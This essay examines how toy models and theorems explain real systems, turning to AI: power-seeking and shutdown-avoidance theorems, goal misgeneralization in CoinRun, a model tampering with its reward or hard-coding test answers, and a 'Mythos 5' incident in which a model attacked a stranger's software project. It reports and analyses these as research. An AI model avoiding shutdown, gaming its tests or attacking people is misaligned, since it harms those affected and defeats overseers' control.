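Dray's radio listeners knew that the catch was possible, because it had happened, but they could not see how. A satellite tag might likewise show that a small bird had crossed an ocean without landing, while ornithologists had no idea where it got the energy. Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, uses one case from ordinary life and another from ornithology to distinguish knowing that something is possible from seeing how it is possible. For Brainard, a how-possibly explanation must be a potential explanation of why the thing actually happens, and must relieve an "imaginative frustration" so that the person can imagine how it could come about.

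This describes what the ladder did for the listeners. But the second condition depends on the audience, and a vivid story can relieve someone's frustration even if it is false. For example, people can easily imagine a machine that resents its makers, but that is not evidence that training could produce one.

In *Elucidating and embedding*, Reinhard (2025) uses research on the origins of life to distinguish two functions of how-possibly explanations. An elucidating explanation specifies and demonstrates a process that could have produced the thing under study. An embedding explanation shows where the thing fits among the possibilities that certain constraints allow. For example, a chemist who found a way RNA could have formed on the early Earth would elucidate its origin. A chemist who worked out which other molecules could have carried genetic information would embed RNA among those alternatives.

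Sometimes an account of what is possible seems to leave nothing else to explain. In *How-Possibly Explanations in (Quantum) Computer Science*, Cuffaro (2014) argues that this is true of the question of why quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones. Hempel had expected anyone who heard about the ladder to want the rest of the explanation, but Cuffaro thinks there is little more to explain in the quantum case.

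Two methods of sorting a list illustrate the argument. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list, puts it first, then repeats this with the remaining numbers. For n numbers this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a list of 1,000. Merge sort repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, and its number of steps grows roughly as n log n, which is about 10,000 for the same list. The code for each method describes all the paths a computer running it could take. Explaining why merge sort is faster requires comparing those sets of paths, and a record of every step taken in one particular run of each method would add very little.

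Cuffaro treats quantum computers the same way. One proposal attributes their speed to interference, in which paths to wrong answers cancel out. Another attributes it to entanglement, which gives a set of quantum particles far more possible joint states than ordinary components have. Cuffaro accepts that further research will have to decide between these proposals, so researchers must find the right one before there is little left to ask. It also helps the sorting example that programmers wrote both methods and know which computer runs each. When a trained network sorts a list correctly, the method it uses is still an open question.

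### Which kind of possibility, and how anyone knows

People who agree that something is possible may mean different things by "possible". A solid ball of gold more than a kilometre across is physically possible, even if none exists anywhere in the universe. A ball of uranium that size is physically impossible, because a chain reaction would start long before it was finished, but it is logically possible, because the idea contains no contradiction. Logical possibility is easy to establish and rules out so little that even Rudyard Kipling's story that the camel got its hump by saying "Humph!" is logically possible.

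For AI systems, a narrower kind of possibility covers what could result from training a network roughly as developers now do. Everything possible in this sense is physically possible, and everything physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case. A demonstration meant to refute a claim of impossibility therefore has to show the kind of possibility that the claim denies. If an engineer says that ordinary training cannot produce a certain behaviour, a consistent story about a machine with that behaviour does not refute the claim, because it shows only that the behaviour is logically possible.

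Models can also mislead people about what is possible. Tan (2022), in *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling*, points out that the standard equations for predators and prey allow tiny fractions of an animal, and that some economic models let information travel instantly, which would violate relativity. Verreault-Julien's account offers a partial defence. People can use the predator equations as evidence that real fox and rabbit numbers could rise and fall for the reason the equations describe, without claiming that a hundredth of a fox is possible.

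Tan is concerned with a harder problem, however. Forecasters can compare a weather model with the next day's weather and correct it. If a model represents something that never happens, there is nothing to compare it with, so it is unclear how anyone could find out that it is a reliable guide to what is possible.

Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, gives an answer based on similarity, building on the work of the philosopher Sònia Roca-Royes. Suppose someone is thinking of buying Joey, a young horse that has never jumped a 1.3-metre fence. The buyer can know that Joey could jump one because other horses of the same breed and size have done so. If no similar horse has ever cleared 2.55 metres, the buyer should suspend judgement about whether Joey could. Which similarities matter depends on the question. A mare's jumps can be good evidence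 of how high Joey could jump, but her having had a foal doesn't show that Joey, a stallion, could have one.

Sjölin Wirling suggests that when nothing similar enough exists, scientists can build something that is, and that they are often doing this when they make a model. Engineers who want to know whether a project could disturb the ecosystem of San Francisco Bay can study a scale model of the bay. The model has to match the bay's tides, river flows and saltiness, but not its surface tension. This doesn't fully answer Tan, because someone still has to judge which similarities are relevant, and that is hardest where data and theory are scarce. But it makes the judgement explicit, so others can challenge it.

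The same test applies to AI. A small network trained by reinforcement learning might resemble a large one closely enough to show that such training can instil an unintended goal. But it would be poor evidence that the large one could deceive its developers in fluent English, since the small one may be unable to write a sentence. Researchers have an advantage over people who study cities, because if they doubt that a kind of training could produce a behaviour, they can often train a network that way, and if the behaviour appears, they know it is possible.

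Ignorance can be mistaken for evidence that something is possible. In *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, Verreault-Julien (2023) notes that the less people know, the more is epistemically possible for them. Researchers know little about the computations inside large networks, so they can rule out few hypotheses about them. Someone who says that a network "may be scheming, for all we know" might therefore be telling us more about their own knowledge than about the network.

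### What a demonstration refutes about AI

Suppose a developer argues that its system needs little testing because it trained the system on a harmless objective. The developer is assuming that a harmless objective cannot lead to harmful behaviour, and a single counterexample is enough to refute that. The kind of counterexample needed depends on which systems the assumption covers. If it covers every conceivable system that pursues an objective, a theorem about an idealised decision-maker is enough. If it covers only networks trained by current methods, the theorem refutes it only with further evidence that such networks resemble the decision-maker in the relevant way.

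An actual network avoids this difficulty, but it still matters which claim the network refutes. The CoinRun network, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, refutes the claim that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal. Nobody was harmed, so a critic might accept that networks can learn the wrong goal but still deny that the result could be dangerous. The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence of danger because it shows that a harmless task can lead to an attack on a real person's project, though it does not by itself explain how.

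A demonstration can also refute the converse claim, that a system which behaves harmfully must have had a harmful objective. If that claim were true, investigators could infer a harmful objective from harmful behaviour.

Showing only that an outcome is possible does not refute many claims about AI, including the claim that a particular system is safe, or that harmful behaviour is too rare to worry about. One of Axelrod's 30 populations with temporary partners reached the threshold for cooperation, after 1,923 periods, and immediately fell back below it. Cooperation on that scale was possible there, but too rare to rely on.

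People also learn less from each new demonstration of the same possibility. Grüne-Yanoff observes that nobody learns anything from a model that shows a possibility everybody already accepts. Most AI safety researchers have accepted for years that a harmless objective can have harmful results, so another proof will not change their minds. They could still learn from a demonstration of a new route to harm, or of a familiar route in a system trained more like the ones people use.

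## The view that a simple model can explain a real system

A textbook can explain why the Earth's orbit is nearly an ellipse with a model that contains only the Sun and the Earth. The model leaves out the Moon and seven other planets, but few people would say that it gives only a possible explanation of the orbit. Some philosophers think that much cruder models can also explain what actually happens, but they disagree about how a model can do this when parts of it are false. Some say that the model captures one real cause, others that the details it gets wrong make no difference, and others that it is accurate when read correctly.

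### Isolating one cause

Experimenters who want to study one cause have to keep other causes out, for example by pumping the air from a tube before dropping a feather down it. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, argues that modellers do the same by making assumptions. Economists who want to study one reason for trade, for example, imagine two countries that each make a single product. Mäki thinks that even an assumption that seems to add something to the world can serve to remove something from it. Assuming that everybody has perfect information seems to give them superhuman minds, but in his view it serves to remove the searching and calculating that actual people have to do.

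On this view, a model full of false assumptions can still correctly describe the cause it isolates. For example, astronomers can check how much the omissions matter in a model of the Earth's orbit that includes only the Sun and the Earth. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and is always roughly four or more times as far from the Earth as the Sun is, so its pull on the Earth is less than a fifteen-thousandth of the Sun's. Astronomers can also use Newton's theory to add that pull if they want a more accurate orbit.

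Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call a toy model "embedded" if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory in this way, and "autonomous" if it does not. They argue that embedded models can give how-actually explanations, because the theory justifies the idealisations. Schelling's checkerboard is autonomous, so researchers have no established theory for estimating the error from ignoring income, for example. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the checkerboard explains only how segregation is possible, though they don't say this of every autonomous model.

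Fitting an autonomous model to data can make it more realistic but harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, marital status and work histories came from demographic records. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp such a model as a whole, the way people can grasp Schelling's.

Mäki also thinks that Schelling isolated only a possible mechanism. It operates on the board because Schelling put it there and kept everything else out, but it may not operate in a particular city. Mäki distinguishes a mechanism that is conceivable, given what people generally believe about society, from one that is plausible because it probably operates in the target. Establishing plausibility takes evidence about specific cases as well as general beliefs. Mäki also warns that a model can turn from a surrogate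 for the world into a substitute for it when researchers keep exploring the model and stop asking whether it resembles anything.

### Worlds that could be real

The economist Robert Sugden is more optimistic. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), he asks what economists learn from Schelling's model and from George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market.

In Akerlof's model, owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. The model measures quality in money and spreads it evenly from zero up to some maximum. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so for every car there is a price that would suit both sides. At any given price p, however, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The cars on sale therefore have an average quality of p/2, and are worth

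1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer on average. Nobody will pay p for something worth 0.75p, so nobody sells a car at any price. If the owners are as ignorant as the buyers, trade takes place normally. The owners' extra knowledge is therefore a difference-maker in the model.

People do buy used cars, so the model is false as a description of any actual market. Akerlof suggested that a weaker form of the same effect might explain why nearly new cars cost so much less than new ones. He gave no evidence that their owners knew much more about them than buyers did. Sugden nevertheless thinks that Akerlof and Schelling give us some reason to accept their explanations, by an argument with four steps:

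1. In the model, a certain cause produces a certain pattern.
2. That cause operates in the actual world.
3. That pattern occurs in the actual world.
4. There is therefore reason to believe that the cause produces the pattern in the actual world.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty. Sugden compares it to an inference from one city to another. Someone who has found segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, presumably because similar forces are at work there. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard's. If people can learn about one city from another, perhaps they can also learn about it from an invented city, provided that the invented city is credible. Sugden means credible in the way that a character in a realistic novel is, by behaving as such a person would.

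This comparison understates what actual cities have in common. Baltimore and Cleveland share mortgage laws, estate agents' habits and a history of migration, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Schelling's checkerboard shares with Cleveland only the features he built into it. An inference from Baltimore to Cleveland can succeed even if nobody knows what really causes segregation, but an inference from the checkerboard depends on whether Schelling found the cause.

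Credibility is also not enough to decide between two believable explanations. Spreading roots and running water are both believable explanations of tiger bush, and Sugden's first three steps could be true of both.

Economists often try to strengthen such arguments by showing that the result is robust, meaning it survives changes in the model's assumptions. Sugden points out that this supports conclusions about other models, and that something else has to connect them to the world. Robustness can even make the cause harder to identify. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg, 2012) examines models in which people prefer to be in the minority but still tend to end up segregated, as long as they care about their wider community. This strengthens Schelling's warning against inferring people's motives from the overall pattern.

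### Details that make no difference

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, deny that these models explain by having features in common with their targets. They say that a very unrealistic model can help to explain a pattern if someone has shown that the details it gets wrong do not affect it. (Grüne-Yanoff's minimal models are a different idea.)

Their main example is the lattice gas, a drastically simplified model of a fluid. Its particles move on a flat grid where each point has six evenly spaced neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves one step in its direction of travel. When two particles meet head-on, they leave in opposite directions along another of the grid's lines. All the collision rules preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (mass times velocity).

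Actual molecules move in three dimensions at many different speeds, and attract and repel one another. But when researchers average the lattice gas over large regions, it flows like a real fluid. In a smooth, steady flow between two walls, the speed at a distance y from the middle is

u(y) = U(1 − y²/h²),

where U is the speed in the middle and h is the distance from the middle to either wall. Halfway to the wall, for example, the fluid moves at 75% of its top speed.

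The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied lattice gases in the 1980s, noted that different laws of interaction between molecules can change a fluid's viscosity but not the basic form of the equations for its large-scale flow. Molasses is more viscous than water, so it flows more slowly under the same pressure, but its curve has the same shape. The molecules are therefore needed to explain why molasses flows slowly, but not why the curve has this shape.

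The molecules matter so little to the shape because most facts about them don't last. Within a few collisions, a molecule is travelling in a new direction at a new speed. But collisions can only move mass and momentum from place to place, not create or destroy them, so these quantities still matter on large scales. Batterman and Rice conclude that fluids need to share only locality (particles affect only others nearby), conservation and symmetry to flow in this way.

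Batterman and Rice use renormalisation to argue that the other details are irrelevant. In this technique, physicists repeatedly replace small blocks of a system with their averages and see which differences between systems disappear. Systems that end up at the same point belong to the same universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences that may be drastic.

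Random numbers provide a simpler example. Suppose a source of random numbers has a mean of 0 and a variance, or average squared distance from the mean, of 1. Adding the numbers in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 gives a new source with the same mean and variance. Each round of this process shrinks the skewness, which measures how lopsided the numbers are, by a factor of √2. It also halves the excess kurtosis, which measures how far the frequency of extreme values differs from that of a bell curve. After ten rounds, the skewness is 1/32 of what it was and the excess kurtosis is 1/1,024. Coin tosses and die rolls, suitably rescaled, approach the same bell curve, so the differences between a coin and a die don't affect the final shape. However, some sources produce extreme values so often that their variance is infinite, and they never approach the bell curve.

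Researchers similarly have to show that a lattice gas belongs with real fluids. Wolfram used kinetic theory, the statistical study of colliding particles, to derive the standard flow equations from the rules of certain lattice gases. But the simplest rules don't work. According to Wolfram Science's *Cellular automaton fluids*, they have trouble producing a flow that behaves the same way in every direction, which is why the usual grid is hexagonal and not square. The flow equations depend on the sum

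S(θ) = Σₖ cos⁴(θ − θₖ),

where θ is a direction in the fluid and the θₖ are the directions in which particles can travel. On the hexagonal grid, this sum is 2.25 for every θ. On a square grid, it is 2 along the grid lines but only 1 along the diagonals, so the fluid would flow differently depending on which way it was going. The shape of the grid looks like an obviously harmless detail, but it decides whether the model works.

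Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objects that Batterman and Rice's account still relies on shared features. If water and the lattice gas belong to the same universality class, then belonging to that class is itself a feature they share. Lange adds that if this membership lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, but scientists do not explain simple models using messy real systems. Batterman and Rice also require an explanation to show why the shared features are necessary and why different systems have them. Lange replies that a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody has explained the symmetry.

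*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice, arguing that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. They want to explain why many different fluids flow alike, not why any particular fluid flows as it does. So neither the lattice gas nor water explains the other. The demonstration that their differences are irrelevant explains the pattern, and without it their resemblance might be a coincidence.

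This answers the objection that membership works both ways, but it means giving up the claim that the model itself explains the target. Lange also seems right that membership is a shared feature, but that does little to weaken Batterman and Rice's main point, since it took mathematics to discover which shared features mattered. Applying the result to water also requires evidence that molecular collisions conserve momentum, which physicists have had for a long time.

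### Reading a model with the right key

Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that toy models can be accurate in much the same way as the map of the London Underground. The map puts stations in the wrong places and straightens most of the lines, so tourists who used it to measure distances would make serious mistakes, but it accurately shows the order of the stations and where the lines meet. Similarly, a model doesn't have to resemble its target if people have the right key for turning facts about the model into claims about the target. Toy models give less precise claims than detailed models, but the claims cover more cases.

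Schelling's board becomes segregated almost regardless of how the pieces start out. From this, Nguyen's key gives the conclusion that a city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation. This is more modest than applying the result directly to cities, which would imply that such a city is bound to become segregated. Susceptibility is a disposition, or a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The claim can therefore be true even if something else keeps the city mixed, just as smokers are susceptible to lung cancer even if they never develop it. Nguyen thinks it plausible that a model read this way explains how its target actually behaves.

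Reutlinger and colleagues had already found a similar defence of toy models inadequate. All objects near the Earth are disposed to fall with the same acceleration, but a feather falls more slowly because of air resistance. Physicists can say how much gravity and air resistance each contribute because they know how the two forces combine. Nobody knows a comparable rule for combining the effects of discrimination, income and preferences about neighbours.

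Verreault-Julien agrees with Nguyen that Schelling's model is accurate about a disposition, but denies that it explains actual segregation. Suppose someone packs a fragile mug so well that it would survive any ordinary knock, then smashes the parcel with tremendous force. The mug was fragile and it broke, but its fragility isn't why it broke. A disposition explains what something did only if the behaviour was a manifestation of that disposition. Otherwise, the model gives only a possible explanation, even though everything it implies about the disposition is true.

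Verreault-Julien concludes that cities would probably still be segregated if nobody had mild preferences for similar neighbours. In surveys, many people say they want a majority of their own group around them, which is a stronger preference than the mild one in the model, and discrimination may separate people whatever they prefer.

Asking whether segregation would have happened without preferences can give the wrong answer when there are two sufficient causes. If two arsonists set fire to opposite ends of a barn, either fire alone would have destroyed it, but both contributed. Similarly, preferences could be a partial cause of segregation that would have happened without them. To find out whether they were, researchers have to look at the process that produced it, as Bayer and colleagues did when they compared neighbouring homeowners.

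### What would have to be true of a trained network

A toy system can attempt a task in two ways. A permitted method works 40% of the time and a forbidden one works 90% of the time, and each success earns one point regardless of the method. Under reinforcement learning, the system will come to use the forbidden method almost always, as long as it tries both often enough at first. If inspectors catch each use of the forbidden method with probability d and deduct c points when they do, that method earns 0.9 − dc points per attempt on average, and the system will learn to prefer the permitted method if dc is greater than 0.5.

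Someone might use this model to explain why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project while trying to finish its task. If the explanation relies on isolation, the isolated cause must have been present. Mythos 5's training must have included tasks on which forbidden methods earned more reward than permitted ones, and those tasks must have affected the network strongly enough to influence what it did in the test. Anthropic's records might establish the first point, but the second would require an experiment, such as training a similar network without those tasks.

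The story's credibility cannot replace this evidence. Readers can tell when a character in a novel behaves implausibly because they have known many people, but they have much less experience with networks. A second network trained in roughly the same way would be a better guide, because it would share features with Mythos 5 that nobody had thought to include in a model, just as Baltimore shares such features with Cleveland.

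An explanation based on universality would require Mythos 5 to belong to a class of systems whose behaviour doesn't depend on the details the toy system leaves out. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's theorem about the pursuit of power, which covers many kinds of decision-maker, has this form. But even a correct proof about a class doesn't show whether a particular network belongs to it. Researchers can look for details that matter by varying them one at a time, and for Mythos 5 they have already found one, the explicit instruction not to attack. The toy system cannot account for the effect of this instruction because it receives no instructions.

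Following Nguyen, someone could say only that this sort of training disposes a network to use forbidden methods when permitted ones are failing. This disposition would explain the attack only if Mythos 5 had it and the attack was a manifestation of it. Tests on other tasks could establish that Mythos 5 has the disposition, but it might still have attacked the maintainer for a different reason, such as taking the exercise for fiction. Researchers could investigate this by giving it an easy, permitted way to finish the task while leaving the evidence about the maintainer unchanged. If it attacked just as often, the disposition could not be the explanation, because permitted methods would not be failing. If the attacks stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, because a system that took the exercise for fiction would also have less reason to attack.

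## Whether theorems about shutdown and power apply to trained systems

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help achieve most goals. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Critics replied that it attributed human instincts to machines. Alexander Turner and several co-authors tried to make the argument more rigorous by proving theorems about which actions serve most goals. Since then, the dispute has been less about the proofs than about whether their assumptions hold for trained networks.

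### Counting the goals that favour survival

The theorems describe an agent in a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. The process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, a reward counts for 90% of its value if it comes one step later and 81% if two steps later. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

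Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across a range of reward functions. If R(s) is the reward for state s and V\*(s) is the total that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, then

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The fraction in front puts the total on the same scale as the reward for a single step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is the average reward of that one state, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

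These averages depend on how likely each reward function is, which is usually unknown, so Turner and colleagues count reward functions instead. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. They say that one action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if it is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements as the other, whichever reward function they start from.

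In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player might go left into a ghost and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is worth 10 in two of them and one of the fruits is worth 10 in the other four, so survival is the better choice in four cases out of six. The proof takes each assignment under which death is best and swaps the values of death and the cherry, which gives an assignment under which survival is best. Each swap gives a different assignment, so at least as many assignments favour survival as favour death.

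Turner and colleagues prove that if one action gives an agent all the options another does, differing only in their labels, and possibly more, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Their shutdown result concerns agents that maximise only their average reward in the long run. For any given state, such an agent does better under most reward functions by ending up somewhere else. The agent can't leave the shutdown state, so under most reward functions it does better by never entering it.

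The theorem doesn't assume that the agent fears death or wants to survive for its own sake, so it refutes the claim that only a machine with something like a survival instinct would have a reason to avoid shutdown. But "most" refers to a count of rearrangements, not to a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to choose some reward functions than others, and usually try to choose good ones.

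A state can also have more power in this sense without being the better choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a place from which it can reach any of three final states, or take a more direct route to two of them. The first place has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the direct route is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the detour is better only if the third state is the best. The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. By this standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because they could have picked the winning number. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative definition for agents that know only some of the policies open to them.

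### Agents that are not optimal

Trained networks are rarely optimal in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function, is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever its settings lead to death, some rearrangement of them leads to survival instead. If n different rearrangements always do this, and never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

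The theorem can apply even to a procedure that isn't sensible. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, chooses death if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses survival. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings are isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

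Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying there, so a procedure that aims for the highest-valued final screen will leave the room under most ways of assigning values to screens. However, DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards the designers offer for items elsewhere, so it isn't retargetable in the relevant way. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better and is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that training methods generally become more retargetable as they improve, since a good method can train a network to do many different things.

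This makes the assumption easier to check, because researchers could change the rewards, train again and see whether the new networks reach different outcomes. But retargetability is a property of the training process, so the theorem shows at most what that process would produce under most of its settings. The behaviour to be explained is that of one network, trained under just one setting. Turner and Tadepalli also did not see how to apply the result to an environment with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

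### Whether trained networks pursue reward

By 2022 Turner had come to doubt another assumption of the first paper, that a reward function describes what a trained agent wants. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this. Those computations may have recognised the rubbish and moved the arm without representing the button. The robot may therefore learn to tidy up without learning to care about the button, even if it later finds out that pressing the button delivers reward.

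In a footnote added to a later version of their paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well. They say this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others. Turner has since said that the first paper made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal much more strongly than the second did.

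Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its language model, Claude, to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Language models do often exploit badly designed tasks, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of calculating them. Turner regards this as an unintended way of completing the task, which need not involve valuing reward for its own sake.

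Some networks may still come to pursue reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that Turner's argument overlooks meta-learning, in which training on many tasks produces a network that can itself learn during a new task. Such a network might learn which actions bring reward and repeat them. Turner has also dropped one of the original arguments, that a network would acquire other goals before it knew about reward, because language models learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to result from ordinary training.

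If Turner is right, rearranging the rewards in a designer's reward function doesn't directly show what goals a trained network has, so a theorem about trained networks has to be about the goals they might have learned.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to prove such a theorem. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's actions in the training states would be optimal. In CoinRun, for example, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end during training.

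The agent is then in a state it never visited in training, and it can't get back to any training state. One action is certain to shut it down, and the others let it carry on. It receives the reward for the shutdown state only once, but it can keep revisiting some other states. Let n be the number of these for which the expected number of visits, discounted for delay, is more than one. If a state is ten steps away and the agent can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ⁹/(1 − γ). This is about 3.9 if γ is 0.9 but only about 0.7 if γ is 0.8, so the state counts towards n only in the first case.

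Suppose n is 4 and the agent has a goal that makes shutdown optimal. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any of the four other states, because the agent would otherwise do better by revisiting one of them. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the four gives a new goal, under which the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly by staying on. There are four possible swaps, which give four different goals. None of them affects the rewards of the training states, so all four goals are still compatible with training. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least four counterparts that favour staying on, and none of these is also the counterpart of another shutdown goal. The share of compatible goals that favour staying on is at least

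n/(n + 1) = 4/5.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Without this assumption, the probability can be very different. For example, suppose there are only five goals, each valuing a different one of five states, and one of those states is shutdown. If training is w times as likely to produce the shutdown goal as any particular one of the others, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 4/(4 + w).

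| How likely the shutdown goal is, compared with each other goal (w) | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
| --- | --- |
| One quarter as likely | 94% |
| Equally likely | 80% |
| 4 times as likely | 50% |
| 16 times as likely | 20% |
| 36 times as likely | 10% |

All five goals are compatible with training in every row, and four of the five favour staying on. Developers who train a system to stop when people ask are trying to make w large, but the theorem doesn't show whether they have succeeded.

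Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

They did not test any of these, and said they would like others to investigate how likely each is to hold. The third is fairly harmless, because a computer has a finite memory. The fourth matters more than it may seem. If the agent loses one point in every state and γ is 0.9, it loses ten points in total by staying on forever but only one by shutting down, so it has a reason to switch itself off as soon as possible.

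The last assumption depends partly on how researchers describe the states. If each state of a language model is the whole transcript of its conversation so far, a new transcript never leads back to one from training, as the theorem requires. But the transcript only gets longer, so the model can never revisit any state. Then n is zero, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to avoid shutdown. A description of the computer and its surroundings might include states that do recur. We can't determine from the theorem which description matches the distinctions that a language model's goals depend on, if it has goals.

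### What the CoinRun networks learned

The CoinRun experiment is the best evidence here on the first two assumptions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues wanted to show that a network in a new situation could keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal, rather than simply stop working, for example by getting stuck.

The researchers trained each network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The character started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places in test levels, the networks generally still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end.

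A character that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so the score can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the network got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was 3.63% better than the baseline, and the replication suggests that the difference could be entirely because the network had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of just 2% greatly improved the networks' pursuit of the coin in the test, and larger shares improved it further. The coin's fixed position therefore made a difference to the unintended behaviour. The 100,000 levels already had many different layouts, but this variety had not helped because the coin was always at the end of the level.

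*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result. A network trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the test. Small variations were less effective in another of Langosco's experiments, in which a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the network still relied on the cheese's position until the region was quite large.

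The CoinRun network might have been heading for the coin, for the wall at the end of the level, or simply to the right. Langosco's team built levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as the goal of the actor, the part of the network that chose the actions. Training also used a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to them.

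These results partly support the assumption that a trained network learns a goal, since the actor behaved consistently and competently in new levels. But the actor's behaviour did not match the critic's value estimates, even though the two shared much of the same network. It is therefore unclear which reward function, if any, should be attributed to the whole network when applying Krakovna and Kramar's theorem.

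The assumption that training chooses randomly among compatible goals fits the results less well. Training places no restrictions on the rewards of states the network never visited, so most compatible goals would assign those states arbitrary values. A network with such a goal might head for a ledge in one test level and a pit in the next. The actual networks extended a simple rule from the training levels to the new ones, and they did so consistently when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points. Even if the coin and the end of the level were the only possible goals, choosing between them with equal probability would have produced many networks that went for the coin.

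Another maze experiment supports the same conclusion. Langosco's team rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Its training was compatible with both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines". The network chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line was in the way. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring more frequent feedback. If they are right, predicting what a network will do about shutdown requires knowing which goals its training makes easy to learn, not just counting the goals compatible with that training.

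These experiments identified one cause of an unintended goal, but they provide no direct evidence about power or shutdown, because the networks had no way to gain power or avoid being shut down.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. The fear is justified only if a wide range of systems are likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and showing that power would be useful to them doesn't establish that. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it.

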